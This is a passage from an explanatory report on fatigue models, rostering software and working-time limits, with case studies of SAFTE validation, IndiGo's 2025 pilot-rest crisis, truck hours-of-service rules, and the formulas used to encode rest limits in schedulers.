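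The researchers divided each score range's share of accidents by its share of working time. A ratio of 1 means that crews had as many accidents as expected from the time they spent in that range. The table gives the results for human error as differences from 1. It counts each crew member involved, and most accidents involved two.

| SAFTE score | Share of working time | Share of human-error cases | Risk compared with average |
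|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 42% | 35% | 16% lower |
| 90 or below | 58% | 65% | 11% higher |
| 80 or below | 35% | 40% | 14% higher |
| 70 or below | 19% | 23% | 21% higher |
| 60 or below | 7% | 10% | 39% higher |
| 50 or below | 2.7% | 4.5% | 65% higher |

Accidents caused by track or equipment showed no such trend. Tired crews also made mistakes consistent with fatigue. For example, failures to obey a stop signal made up a 58% larger share of errors at scores of 70 or below than of all errors, although this figure is based on only 12 cases.

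The researchers calculated a correlation of −0.93 between score and accident risk from six score ranges, and averaging over hundreds of people removes most of the individual variation. The correlation therefore does not mean that the model can predict who will have an accident. Only 33 cases had scores of 50 or below, and the main analysis left out crews who consistently worked at night, a group that a scheduler especially needs to handle correctly.

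The results still support using the model to compare rosters, but they also show the limits of what better rosters can achieve. If every working hour had carried the same risk as hours with scores above 90, there would have been about 16% fewer human-error accidents, assuming fatigue caused the whole difference. A good score does not rule out an accident, since 35% of human-error accidents occurred at scores above 90. It does not rule out fatigue either, because the researchers had no information about sleep disorders, sick children or other causes of a bad night.

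The data contained no natural cutoff. Risk was already above average for scores of 90 or below and rose steadily as scores fell. The researchers chose 70 because below it the risk of human-error accidents was reliably higher than both the average and the risk of other accidents. They left others to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### A safe score that may not be safe

Tabak and Raslear (2010), in *Procedures for Validation and Calibration of Human Fatigue Models*, applied a similar test to FAID, which narrowly passed. The relationship between its scores and human-error accidents was statistically significant at p = 0.045, with a cutoff of 0.05. For other accidents, where a valid model should show no relationship, p was 0.071. These two results are too similar to show convincingly that FAID detects fatigue rather than something else about the work.

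The accident data also did not show a FAID score at which risk becomes unacceptable. The researchers therefore compared FAID with SAFTE-FAST and estimated that a SAFTE score of 70 corresponds to a FAID score of about 60. FAID scores above 80 correspond to SAFTE scores below 50, a level they call severely fatigued.

Three years earlier, Transport Canada had told airlines that FAID scores below 80 were "broadly consistent with a safe system of work". By the later American estimate, a company that followed this advice could accept rosters well past the point where accident risk rises. The rail safety regulator in New South Wales also warned that workers with scores below 80 may still be fatigued.

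Drew Dawson and Adam Fletcher, who published the FAID model with a colleague, were on the project team for the Canadian guide. Steven Hursh helped develop SAFTE and led its validation. Developers know their models best but have an interest in the result, so a company should prefer thresholds that independent researchers have checked against work like its own.

Transport Canada's guide tells companies to set a lower and an upper threshold, and to schedule at least 97.5% of hours below the lower one and none above the upper one. Up to 1.25% of the hours actually worked may exceed the upper threshold, but the company must act at once when this happens. In a depot where 100 people work 160 hours each in four weeks, 1.25% is 200 hours. Five people could each work 40 of those hours and the depot would still meet its target, so someone also has to check each worker's results.

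### What Brazilian crews reported

Rodrigues, Furlan and colleagues (2024), in *Aircrew rostering workload patterns and associated fatigue and sleepiness scores*, compared SAFTE-FAST's predictions with how tired airline crew members in Brazil said they were. They had to discard 47 of the 263 responses they could match to a roster, because the software counted the person as asleep while filling in the questionnaire.

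For the other 216, predicted effectiveness fell as self-rated fatigue rose, as expected, but the correlation was only −0.24, which explains about 6% of the variation in the ratings. The predicted score fell only from 97.8 at the lowest fatigue rating to 93.7 at the highest, which would still count as well rested by the railroad standard.

The ratings are an imperfect benchmark because each person answered only once, and people who are short of sleep tend to underestimate their impairment. But if they underreported their fatigue, a model that predicts even less fatigue than they reported would be further off than the ratings suggest. The average ratings also followed the same daily pattern as 1,065 errors that an earlier study found in 155,327 hours of flight data from a Brazilian airline.

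The researchers suspect that the model doesn't account for workload. It reproduced the rise in fatigue after midnight but not the one between 18:00 and midnight, when many crews have already made several flights. Crew members who had been on duty for more than the average of 25.4 hours in the previous week were about seven times as likely to report high fatigue as those who had been on duty for less. This estimate is very uncertain because there were so few reports of high fatigue, and the plausible range is 1.7 to 30 times.

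On this basis, they propose three limits for any period of 168 hours, or seven days:

- at most 44 hours on duty;
- at most 15 flights;
- at most 19 flights and long waits combined, where a long wait is more than an hour between two flights.

A crew member who is on duty for 40 hours and makes 14 flights with six long waits meets the first two limits but breaks the third. Only 6.7% of the seven-day periods in 7,149 rosters from 2023 exceeded any of the limits, so the researchers expect the limits to have little effect on productivity.

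These limits are easy for a scheduler to check, but the evidence for the exact numbers is thin. The researchers set them to exclude roughly the top 2.5% of their questionnaire sample, rather than at points where risk jumps. They estimated the benefit by applying their own equations to the rosters, and nobody has yet measured it in crews who work under the new limits. The average peak fatigue score would fall by only 2.5%, though the highest scores would fall more. Several of the researchers work with aircrew associations, which have an interest in tighter limits.

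### How assumed sleep changes the result

The truck driver's two columns showed how strongly a prediction can depend on assumed sleep. *Evaluating the root causes of fatigue and associated risk factors* (Rodrigues, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) measured the same effect in Brazilian airline rosters. It used the fatigue hazard area, a total that reflects how far and for how long a crew member's SAFTE score falls below 77 during takeoffs and landings.

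The software's default assumptions were that crews nap before a night shift, go to bed early before a morning one and commute for an hour. But of 796 people who answered a questionnaire, 46% did not usually nap before night shifts, about a third did not go to bed early, and a quarter commuted for two hours. The researchers corrected the assumptions for these people one at a time.

| Corrected assumption | Increase in fatigue hazard area |
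|---|---|
| No nap before night shifts | 43–63% |
| No early bedtime before morning shifts | 35–54% |
| Two-hour commute instead of one | 14–21% |

None of these corrections changed the roster. A company that wants to use a fatigue model could therefore start by surveying how its staff sleep and commute, which costs little and may matter more than the choice of model. But a planner can also misuse the model's sleep and commute settings, for example by assuming a longer nap so that a failing roster passes.

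Estimated sleep is sometimes good enough for a fatigue model. Hursh, Gertler and Raslear, in *Measurement and Estimation of Sleep in Railroad Worker Employees*, found no substantial difference between SAFTE scores based on estimated sleep and scores based on workers' logbooks. But errors that cancel out across a workforce can still be large for one person. Even accurate sleep data may not be enough. Sherry and Philbrick (2017), in *Modelling the effectiveness of fatigue countermeasures in rail operations*, compared several models and found that none was very good at predicting the effects of restricted sleep, which is typical of rail work.

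### When a score contradicts a worker

Suppose a pilot says she is too tired to fly, but a fatigue model gives her roster a score of 95. The score accounts for her work hours but not her child's illness, and it may include a nap she never took. Document 9966, as quoted in the 2024 study by Rodrigues and colleagues, calls fatigue models "only one tool of many" and tells states not to rely on them alone when judging an airline's fatigue risk management. The study adds that airlines should not use a good score as their only reason to loosen a limit, reject a crew member's fatigue report or declare a demanding roster safe.

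Accident investigators face the same problem. Hursh and colleagues wrote in 2006 that a model based only on work schedules is unsuitable for judging how tired a particular person was. Tabak and Raslear reported in 2010 that the Federal Railroad Administration was using the same software to rule out fatigue as a cause of accidents. This could be reasonable if investigators also found out how the crew had slept, but not if they looked only at the work schedule.

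A bad score is more useful than a good one. If a roster scores badly even when the model assumes that everyone naps, goes to bed early and sleeps well, the employer has good reason to change it without waiting for complaints. The employer still needs crews' fatigue reports when the score is good, and repeated reports from people with good scores are a sign that the model's assumptions are wrong.

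## What happened when optimised schedules met fatigue limits?

Researchers can use fatigue scores to compare whole sets of rules as well as single rosters. In *Hours of Service Regulations in Road Freight Transport*, Goel and Vidal (2014) used the same software to plan the same deliveries under the trucking rules of the United States, Canada, the European Union and Australia, then estimated the accident risk of each plan. Countries also differ in their roads, freight and policing, so this experiment isolates the effect of the rules better than national crash statistics can.

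### One scheduler under four sets of trucking rules

Goel and Vidal tested the software on 56 problems, each covering deliveries from Monday to Saturday to customers with fixed opening hours. The software kept a pool of route plans, combined them and improved the results with small changes. It looked for a legal sequence of driving, breaks and rest for each route, and tried to minimize the total distance. Goel and Vidal then entered the schedules into a calculator from the British safety regulator. The calculator estimates risk from the start time and length of each shift, the breaks within it and the sleep a driver is likely to lose over the week.

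In the table, distance is relative to plans that ignored hours rules altogether, and risk is relative to the basic European rules.

| Rules | Extra distance | Estimated accident risk |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1.6% | 1.06 |
| United States, before July 2013 | 2.1% | 1.04 |
| Australia, accredited carriers | 2.2% | 1.10 |
| United States, from July 2013 | 2.9% | 1.03 |
| EU, with all optional rules | 3.1% | 1.03 |
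| Australia, standard | 4.0% | 1.08 |
| EU, with split breaks and rests only | 4.2% | 1.01 |
| EU, basic | 4.9% | 1.00 |

Safer rules generally led to longer driving distances, but Australia's standard rules were less safe and also led to longer distances than the European rules with all their options. Goel and Vidal attribute this to Australia's seven-hour minimum rest. The frequent short breaks Australia also required did not make up for the lost sleep.

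Results varied widely around these averages between the test problems. Hours rules added the most distance and made the most difference to risk where work was tightly packed. In one group of problems, drivers worked only about a third of the time, and the American rules added no distance. In another, where drivers would have worked more than 72 hours a week without any rules, the basic European rules added 24% to the distance, and the estimated risk was a third higher under the looser Australian rules than under the European ones.

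These risk figures come from a formula rather than crash data. The experiment left out Europe's rules on night work and assumed that drivers follow the plan. In practice, according to *A concise guide to existing and emerging vehicle routing problem variants* (2019), a company can verify that a legal schedule exists, but drivers make most of the decisions about breaks and rest.

### Why a maximum becomes routine

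The European rules let truck drivers shorten some of their daily rests and drive for an extra hour on some days. Legislators may have meant these options for unexpected traffic, but the software planned with them from the start because they reduced the distance driven. The average time on duty between two long rests rose from 8 hours 12 minutes to 8 hours 43 minutes. When the software minimized the number of trucks first and the distance second, using every option in the European rules saved ten trucks out of 412.

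Goel and Vidal conclude that economic pressure can push companies to use the options regularly. A company that schedules all three permitted short rests every week has none left for a day when a driver gets stuck in traffic.

The cause is the objective, as it was with Ana's seven shifts in the control room. An objective that counts only distance or wages gives no value to leaving free an hour that could legally be worked. A human planner might leave it free because she remembers last winter's snow. The software accounts for snow only if someone has included it in the travel times or required a buffer.

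Solvers for linear problems can measure this pressure as a shadow price, the amount by which the objective would improve if a limit were loosened by one unit. A positive shadow price means that the roster has reached the limit and that loosening it would improve the objective. If the shadow price is zero, loosening the limit slightly would make no difference, as with the drivers who worked only a third of the time. An optimised schedule therefore brings only the people whose hours are scarcest up to the limit.

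Being able to rearrange a whole schedule also makes stricter limits cheaper. Goel (2014), in *Hours of service regulations in the United States*, simulated how carriers would replan their routes if the rules changed. According to a summary on telematique.eu (2013), lowering the American driving limit from 11 hours to ten would reduce accident risk by around 5% and raise transport costs by less than 1%. A nine-hour limit would reduce risk by up to 10% and raise costs by less than 2%. The simulated carriers replan perfectly, but India's largest airline had much more trouble when its pilots' limits became stricter.

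### IndiGo and the new pilot-rest rules

India's Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA) introduced its new rules in two phases in 2025, after a court order that April. According to *Government turns heat on IndiGo* (Kumar, 2025), 15 of the 22 provisions applied from July 1 and the other seven from November 1. The rules raised weekly rest from 36 hours to 48. They also extended the official night by an hour, so it runs from midnight to 6 a.m., and cut the number of night landings allowed from six to two.

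IndiGo carries about 60% of India's domestic passengers and was operating more than 2,000 flights a day. In *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*, aviation minister Naidu (2025) told parliament that the airline had promised full compliance and said it was ready for its winter schedule.

The disruption began on December 2. Over the next three days IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, stranding more than 300,000 passengers, according to News On AIR's *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (2026). On December 5 it operated only 706 flights. Most accounts repeat the three-day figure, but Free Press Journal (2026) reports an official total of 5,689 cancellations for the month.

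A cap on night landings can turn a short delay into a cancellation. Suppose a crew may make at most two landings between midnight and 6 a.m., and is due to land at 23:40, 01:30 and 03:30. The roster is legal because only the last two landings fall within those hours. If the first flight lands half an hour late, at 00:10, all three landings would count towards the cap, so the crew must stop after the second. Unless a rested crew is waiting at that airport, the airline has to cancel the third flight. The aircraft and crew are then in the wrong city the next morning, which puts further flights at risk.

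### What the inquiry found

A four-member DGCA committee blamed "over-optimisation of operations", poor preparation for the new rules, deficient software support and weak management. *IndiGo flight disruptions* (Sharma, 2026) reports that IndiGo had designed its rosters to maximize duty periods, with minimal margins for recovery. The airline also relied more on "dead-heading" (flying crews as passengers to where their next flight starts) and on switching aircraft between routes. Both practices save money on a normal day, but they make each flight depend on more of the other flights running on time.

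The published findings do not specify what was wrong with the software. It may have handled the new rules badly, or it may have worked as managers intended and produced legal rosters with no slack. The emphasis on maximum use of crews and aircraft suggests the second explanation, but the first is also possible given the reference to deficient software.

It is also unclear how short of pilots IndiGo was. An internal document seen by Hindustan Times counted 4,575 pilots in November for 307 Airbus aircraft, or about seven and a half two-pilot crews per aircraft. That was 891 more pilots than a benchmark of six crews per aircraft requires. But Business Today's *DGCA exemption for IndiGo on ‘pilot rest periods’ ends today* (2026), citing officials' figures, reports fewer than six crews per aircraft in December and seven in February. The counts may differ because one includes every pilot on the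 payroll and the other only those available to fly.

The benchmark may also be too low for India's new rules. Raising weekly rest from 36 hours to 48 cuts the hours in which an airline can use a pilot by 9%, from 132 a week to 120. The limits on night work reduce them further, especially for an airline with many night and early-morning flights.

Business Today's *Inside IndiGo’s FY26 hiring gap* (2026) contrasts 18,000 additional flights in the financial year with only 330 additional pilots. The extra flights come to about 49 a day, roughly 2.5% of the schedule, while the extra pilots are about 7% of the November count. IndiGo's pilot numbers therefore grew proportionally faster than its flights, though perhaps not fast enough for rules that require more pilots per flight.

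By February, IndiGo had raised its spare crew capacity from zero to about 3%. Mathrubhumi's *IndiGo assures stable operations after FDTL relaxations conclude* (2026) gives a figure of 4,640 captains and first officers at that time. If this figure is comparable with the November one, the airline had added only 65 pilots. Daily flights had dropped from more than 2,000 to 1,862, so most of the new spare capacity seems to have come from flying less.

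### The exemption and the fine

To get IndiGo flying again, the DGCA exempted it from parts of the night rules until February 10, 2026. According to Civilsdaily, the official night for IndiGo's Airbus A320 pilots ended at 5 a.m. again, and crews could make up to six night landings. The regulator also withdrew a clause that had stopped airlines from substituting other time off for weekly rest, and lent IndiGo 12 of its inspectors to work as pilots.

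The exemption helped stranded passengers, but it loosened the rules for the hours when alertness is lowest. The alternative was to cancel flights until the remaining ones fitted the new limits, and the DGCA also ordered IndiGo to reduce its schedule. The reported findings include no measure of how tired the crews were before or during the exemption.

The regulator fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, about $2.5 million. Of this, 18 million was for six violations, including a failure to keep adequate buffers. The rest was a penalty of three million rupees a day for the 68 days from December 5 to February 10, when the exemption was in force. Infinity Compliance's *IndiGo hit with record ₹22 crore fine for Dec chaos* (2026), a copy of a Hindustan Times report, says the daily penalty was for breaking the night rules from which IndiGo was exempt.

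The fine was 0.31% of IndiGo's annual profit. A consultant quoted in the report equated it to the cost of employing about 20 pilots. By that estimate, a 3% buffer, or about 137 pilots, would cost some 1.5 billion rupees a year. That is seven times the fine, so the fine alone would not persuade an airline to keep the buffer, but IndiGo also paid more than 7.5 billion rupees in refunds, five times the buffer's yearly cost. A scheduler that minimizes the cost of a normal week does not count the fine or the refunds.

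The DGCA warned several managers and had the head of the operations control center removed from his duties. IndiGo also had to pledge a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which the regulator releases in stages as the airline reforms its staffing, software and management.

### Later developments in India

In February 2026, the DGCA said that IndiGo's exemptions had ended and the airline must now comply fully with the approved rules (News On AIR, *DGCA says temporary FDTL exemptions granted to IndiGo concludes*, 2026). But the new limits are still not fully in force. *DGCA Extends Pilot Rest Rule Deadline To March 2027* (Sam, 2026) reported in October that the regulator had extended a set of relaxations for airlines for the third time, until March 31, 2027. Crews may make up to three landings instead of two in certain parts of the night, on conditions that include a rest twice as long as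 the duty.

Airlines say the full rules would require around 25% more pilots at a time of high fuel prices and longer routes. IndiGo's managing director asked for a review of the rules in July, according to Free Press Journal's *IndiGo MD Rahul Bhatia Calls For Review Of Pilot Duty Rules* (2026). The Federation of Indian Pilots wants the regulator to withdraw the extensions and publish the data behind them. The federation's head complains in The New Indian Express' *Pilots’ body urges DGCA to strictly enforce flight duty hours* (2026) that temporary exemptions have become long-term practice.

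The pilots' complaint has some merit even if the airlines' cost estimates are right. An airline that hires early pays for extra pilots before its competitors have to, so each extension rewards those that waited. Skift's *IndiGo Chairman Admits Failures, Rejects Claims Airline ‘Engineered’ Meltdown* reports the chairman's denial that IndiGo caused the crisis deliberately or tried to influence the rules. The regulator's findings also describe bad planning rather than a deliberate scheme, but other airlines will have noticed that the crisis led to looser limits.

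The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026) reports that IndiGo's chief executive has since left. India's competition authority is investigating whether the airline abused its dominant position during the disruption. IndiGo has offered to convene a crisis group within 15 minutes of any large disruption and to provide alternative flights or refunds, according to *CCI Seeks Comments on IndiGo’s Market Dominance Case Offer* (2026). These commitments would help passengers after a roster collapses but would not make a collapse less likely.

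### Air India's change of crew software

In June 2025, the DGCA ordered Air India to remove three managers from crew scheduling after the airline disclosed that crew members had flown despite lapses in licensing, rest and recent flying experience. According to The Week's *DGCA orders AI to remove 3 officials for rostering lapses* (2025), a review revealed the violations after Air India switched from the ARMS system to CAE's crew-management software. Skift's *Indian Regulator Cites Air India for Past Safety Lapses, Removes 3 Officials* dates the switch to the previous year.

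This does not show that either program was faulty. It is unclear from the reports whether the violations happened under the old system, the new one or both, and whether the software missed them, worked from incorrect records, or raised warnings that staff ignored. The regulator referred to "unauthorised" crew pairings and criticised the airline for not disciplining those responsible, which suggests that people bypassed the procedures.

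The case shows that an airline can break rest rules repeatedly before anyone notices, and that a change of software is a good time to check for violations. The new program needs the old rosters and licensing records anyway, so testing them against the rules takes little extra work.

On the same day, the DGCA sent Air India a separate notice about two flights from Bengaluru to London, on May 16 and 17, that inspectors found in a spot check had exceeded the ten-hour limit on flight time. *Air India warned for breaching pilots' flight duty timings*, a Reuters report carried by Dubai Eye 103.8, presents the two flights as the reason for removing the managers, but a report by the Indian news agency PTI, published in The Week, treats the two matters separately. The Wire notes that neither concerns the crash of an Air India flight in Ahmedabad on June 12.

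### Closing late and opening early

Shops and cafés often use software that forecasts sales for short blocks of the day and assigns just enough staff to each. The cheapest person to schedule for the last block of one day may also be the cheapest for the first block of the next. American workers call working both shifts a "clopening". Someone who locks up at 23:00 and returns at 06:00 has seven hours off, and perhaps five to sleep.

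United States federal law sets no minimum rest between shifts for adult shop workers, so it allows a scheduler to have the same person close a shop at night and open it the next morning. In August 2014, The New York Times described the life of a Starbucks barista whose hours were set by scheduling software. Starbucks promised almost immediately to stop having the same person close and then open. A scheduler can enforce this rule with one more inequality like those in the control-room example.

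Seattle's Secure Scheduling Ordinance, which took effect in July 2017, covers large retail and food-service chains. It requires two weeks' notice of schedules and extra pay for later changes. It also gives workers the right to ten hours off between a closing and an opening shift. Those who agree to less are paid time and a half for the hours they work before the ten hours are up. If someone who earns $20 an hour closes at 23:00 and opens at 06:00, three hours qualify, so the short rest costs the employer an extra $30. That is close to the €30 penalty that failed to prevent Ana's short rest in the control room. The main protection is therefore the right to refuse, but a worker who depends on her manager for hours may not feel free to use it.

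Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, surveyed service workers in Seattle and in comparison cities before and after the law. Schedules in Seattle became more predictable relative to those elsewhere, and workers there reported better sleep, greater well-being and more economic security. The comparison cities help rule out national trends as the cause. But the law changed notice, pay and rest together, so the survey cannot show how much of the better sleep came from longer gaps between shifts. Some of it may have come from workers knowing their schedules two weeks ahead.

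### Delivery riders in China

A delivery platform controls pace as well as hours. Its dispatch algorithm chooses which rider gets an order and how many minutes the trip may take. In September 2020, the Chinese magazine Renwu reported that the time allowed for a three-kilometer delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Riders who feared penalties for lateness sped or rode against traffic. The algorithm learned from records of completed trips, which included delivery times but not the risks riders took, so these faster trips made shorter deadlines look achievable.

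Chinese regulators responded in 2021 by telling platforms to base their targets on moderate delivery times instead of the strictest ones. Platforms have also limited riders' hours. Meituan, the largest, has said its app reminds riders to rest after eight hours and logs them off after 12.

A forced log-off is a hard constraint only within one app, so a rider who reaches the limit can switch to a competitor's. The protection also depends on which hours the app counts. If it counted only time with an order, a rider who spent three hours waiting could be out for 15 hours before reaching the 12-hour limit. Twelve hours is also a high limit, since accident rates in other kinds of work begin to rise after about nine.

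In December 2025, China's market regulator published a national standard for food-delivery platforms that also covers the treatment of riders. It is a recommended standard, so it does not bind platforms the way a mandatory one would.

### Amazon's studies of pace and injury

Limits on hours also don't restrict how fast people work within them. In December 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's committee on health and labor, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, published findings from Amazon's internal research on the pace of work. One study, Project Soteria, linked a faster pace to more injuries and recommended easing discipline for workers who missed speed targets. Another, Project Elderwand, examined workers who pick items from shelves that robots bring to them, and estimated that their risk of injury increased beyond 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift.

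The limit works out to one pick every 18.6 seconds if the worker takes no breaks. At 300 picks an hour, she would reach it after about six and a half hours. Software that already counts every pick could then move her to another task, provided the new task does not strain the same shoulder and wrist. According to the committee, Amazon decided against such changes because of concerns about productivity and customer service.

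Amazon rejected the report as factually wrong and accused the committee of relying on outdated documents and unverifiable anecdotes. It said a later internal review had found Soteria's analysis flawed, and that the company's recorded injury rate had fallen by 28% since 2019.

A falling injury rate does not rule out pace as a cause of injuries, because better equipment or training could be lowering the rate. The link between pace and injury does not prove that pace is the cause either, since the fastest jobs may also involve the most awkward movements. Independent researchers would need the underlying data to separate these effects. In the meantime, a cap near 1,940 picks would be a reasonable precaution, because other evidence on repetitive work also shows that risk rises with time spent on the same movement.

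### Five kinds of failure

These cases went wrong in different ways, and a measure that prevents one kind of failure may do nothing about another.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | No minimum rest between shop shifts; no cap on picks | Add a limit on whatever causes the strain |
| Wrong rule | Australia's seven-hour rest; European short rests open to routine use | Change the number, or reserve the option for real delays |
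| No buffer | IndiGo's winter schedule | Plan for spare crews or fewer flights |
| Bad data | Riders' hours on other apps | Collect hours from every employer or platform |
| Limit relaxed under pressure | IndiGo's exemption and the later extensions | Decide in advance what to cut before anyone loosens the limit |

Air India may belong under bad data, but staff may also have ignored correct warnings, and the published reports do not settle which.

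IndiGo appears twice because one failure led to the other. Without spare crews, the airline could not fly its schedule within the stricter rules, and the stranded passengers gave the regulator a strong reason to loosen them. A regulator tightening a limit could reduce this risk by asking each company, months before the start date, for a full roster that follows the new rules and still works when some flights run late and some crew call in sick. In 2025, the Indian government accepted IndiGo's assurance that it was ready.

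## How is a limit written into a scheduler, and should it ever bend?

A scheduler can enforce a rest between a closing shift and an opening shift with a single inequality. Making that inequality match the law is harder because the programmer has to decide when a shift ends and which clock to use, and account for what the worker did before the new roster began. The firm then has to decide what should happen when no roster meets every limit.

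### From a rest rule to a formula

The control room could manage with two inequalities because it had only two kinds of shift. A more general version uses start and end times. Suppose shift i starts at s(i) and ends at e(i), and x(w, i) equals 1 if worker w has that shift. Whenever shift j follows shift i and s(j) − e(i) is less than 11 hours, the roster must satisfy

x(w, i) + x(w, j) ≤ 1

for every worker w. The program works out the forbidden pairs from the timetable, so it still works if the team later takes over the evening shift, which would have defeated the old code.

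To satisfy the Working Time Directive, the scheduler also has to limit the length of a shift:

e(i) − s(i) ≤ 13

Someone who works for at most 13 hours and then rests for at least 11 always gets 11 hours of rest within 24 hours of starting work.

Correct formulas can still give wrong answers if the times are wrong. A rest from 23:00 to 10:00 looks like 11 hours but lasts only 10 on the night when the clocks go forward. Programmers can avoid this by storing every time in UTC, the international standard time, which has no summer time. The European truck rules prescribe UTC, but *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law* (Müller and Joosten, 2023) reports that no tachograph, the device that records a driver's activities, uses it. This matters because *To drive or not to drive* (Fernández-Duque, Joosten and colleagues, 2021) showed that the prescribed way of interpreting tachograph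 data is highly sensitive to small changes in the recording.

The scheduler must also take the previous roster into account. If it starts each Monday with an empty record, it will allow someone who finishes a Sunday night shift at 07:00 to begin a day shift immediately.

### Any seven days or a calendar week

Suppose a firm limits its workers to 60 hours a week, and h(w, d) is the number of hours that worker w works on day d. A calendar-week limit adds up the hours from Monday to Sunday:

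h(w, Mon) + h(w, Tue) + … + h(w, Sun) ≤ 60

A rolling limit covers any seven days in a row, so it needs one inequality for every day d:

h(w, d) + h(w, d+1) + … + h(w, d+6) ≤ 60

A worker could have Monday and Tuesday off, then work 12 hours a day from Wednesday through Friday of the following week. He would work 60 hours in each calendar week and have 12 hours off between shifts, so his schedule would meet both the calendar-week limit and the 11-hour rest rule. But he would work 120 hours over ten consecutive days.

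| Seven days starting on | Hours worked |
|---|---|
| Monday, week 1 | 60 |
| Tuesday, week 1 | 72 |
| Wednesday, Thursday, Friday or Saturday, week 1 | 84 |
| Sunday, week 1 | 72 |
| Monday, week 2 | 60 |

This roster violates the rolling limit. The European truck rules apply their 56-hour driving limit to calendar weeks, and the limit of 90 hours over two weeks only partly makes up for that.

Counting whole days is still imprecise when shifts cross midnight. Rodrigues and colleagues intend the software to apply their 44-hour duty limit for airline crews to every 168-hour period as it builds the roster. The program needs to test only the periods that begin when a duty begins or end when a duty ends, because total duty time always reaches its maximum in one of these.

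Commercial software may offer both kinds of limit. *Work limits*, part of the documentation for Timefold's scheduling product, lists 12 types, with separate entries for minutes worked per fixed period and in a rolling window. A customer who picks the wrong entry could get the ten-day run above without any error message.

Limits of this kind also make it harder to find the best schedule. *An iterative Constraint Programming approach to integrate maximum workload constraints* (Terrien and Briand, 2026) tested 702 artificial factory-scheduling problems that capped how many shifts each operator could work within given periods. With 45 minutes per problem, the solver found a provably best schedule for 171 problems when it had every limit from the start, and for 205 (29%) when it began with only some of the limits and added others as its draft schedules broke them. In an earlier study without workload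 limits, the solver had solved about 60% of such problems in an hour.

Adding limits gradually saves time, but the drafts along the way may break limits that the solver has not yet added. If time runs out, the software should issue only a schedule that it has checked against every limit.

### One legal text, several readings

Article 6 of the European truck rules allows nine hours of driving a day, or ten hours up to twice a week. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) wrote this as a two-line formula in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*. The formula takes a list of the week's daily driving times and checks that none exceeds ten hours and no more than two exceed nine.

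The formula is exact, but someone has to decide which driving times belong in the list. A "daily driving time" runs from one daily rest to the next, so it can start on Sunday evening and end on Monday morning. The article does not specify which week such a period belongs to.

Suppose a driver drives for ten hours on Wednesday, on Friday, overnight from Sunday to Monday, and again the following Thursday. If the overnight trip counts toward the week when it started, the first week has three long days and the driver has broken the law. If it counts toward the week when it ended, each week has two and the driving is legal. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) reports that programs for reading tachographs differ on this and so "implement different laws". Some let the user pick the reading that gives the smallest fine.

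The weekly-rest rules are harder still. de Almeida Borges, Conejero Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Order Traffic Fine*, translated several of them into formal logic. After talking to lawyers, they consider their reading reasonable but say that others are possible. In simplified form, the rules are:

- A regular weekly rest lasts at least 45 hours.
- In any two consecutive weeks, one of the two rests may be as short as 24 hours, but the driver must make up the missing time in one block by the end of the third week afterward.
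- A rest that falls in two weeks may count in either, but not in both.

In one of the study's examples, a driver takes four rests of 68 hours and one of 45 hours over six weeks. These total 317 hours, 47 more than six regular rests would give. The schedule is still illegal, because five rests cannot count for six weeks.

Another example has weekly rests of 44, 45, 45, 45, 24 and 45 hours. The first is an hour short, and the driver has to make up that hour by the end of the fourth week. None of the next three rests has an hour to spare, so taking the hour from one of them makes that rest short too, and the driver eventually has two short rests in a row, which the rules forbid. The six weeks together are illegal, although the first five could be legal if a longer rest followed, and so could the last five if the driver made up the missing 21 hours later. The study shows that the two weeks that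 cause such a conflict can be any distance apart, so a program that looks back only a month will sometimes approve an illegal roster.

Where the law gives the driver a choice, as with a rest that falls partly in each of two weeks, the programmer can make that choice a decision variable. Where the law is silent, as with the overnight trip, the scheduler can require the roster to pass under both readings. This rules out a few rosters that may be legal, but no inspector's software can then find a violation on that point. A lawyer should approve each reading and the firm should record it, because otherwise only the programmer knows which reading the software enforces.

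Legislators could remove some of these problems. *When logic lays down the law* (Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues, 2018) argues that laws meant for automatic enforcement should be unambiguous from the start.

The choice of formal language also matters. Müller and Joosten calculate that a straightforward version of the 56-hour driving limit in one standard logic would need more than 10^2784 alternatives, because it lists every way to fit the driving into the 10,080 minutes of a week. If d(t) equals 1 in each minute of driving, an integer program needs only one line:

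Σ d(t) ≤ 3,360

Even translating a legal limit perfectly into a formula does not make a roster less tiring. Müller and Joosten describe scheduling as the search for the legal week with the most driving, and an exact formula helps software find that week.

### Giving alertness a floor

An optimizer can include a fatigue model and track predicted alertness along the schedule, much as it might track the fuel in a tank. If A(k) is alertness at stop k, the scheduler calculates

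A(k+1) = F(A(k), time awake, time asleep, time of day)

where F stands for the model's equations, and requires A to stay at or above a chosen floor throughout each drive.

Bowden (2016) built such a scheduler for truckers in the dissertation *Behavioral Logistics and Fatigue Management in Vehicle Routing and Scheduling Problems*. The route is fixed, and the program sets where and for how long the driver rests. It looks for the shortest schedule that meets delivery deadlines and the U.S. hours-of-service rules. It recalculates alertness every 15 minutes, because alertness may be lowest in the middle of a drive. The alertness scale runs from 1 to 21, with 7 as the threshold of sleepiness and 14 as high alertness. The table shows averages over 30 test problems.

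| Alertness floor | Length of schedule | Increase | Lowest alertness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.20 h | – | 7.9 |
| 7.07 | 99.22 h | 0.02% | 7.9 |
| 8.15 | 100.37 h | 1.18% | 8.3 |
| 9.24 | 104.65 h | 5.49% | 9.3 |

The lowest floor added almost no time to a week's work because most legal schedules already met it, while the highest added about five and a half hours. These figures are probably optimistic, since Bowden assumed that drivers start the week rested at 6 a.m. and sleep well during every long rest.

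When he applied the model to a real driver's logbook, with workdays that typically ran from 1 a.m. to noon, starting alertness made a large difference. The lowest predicted alertness that week was 7.11 if the driver began well rested and 5.89 if he began tired. American law requires time off before the week starts but does not require anyone to check whether the driver slept. A scheduler with an alertness floor therefore needs to ask about sleep before the first shift and postpone the start if the driver has slept too little.

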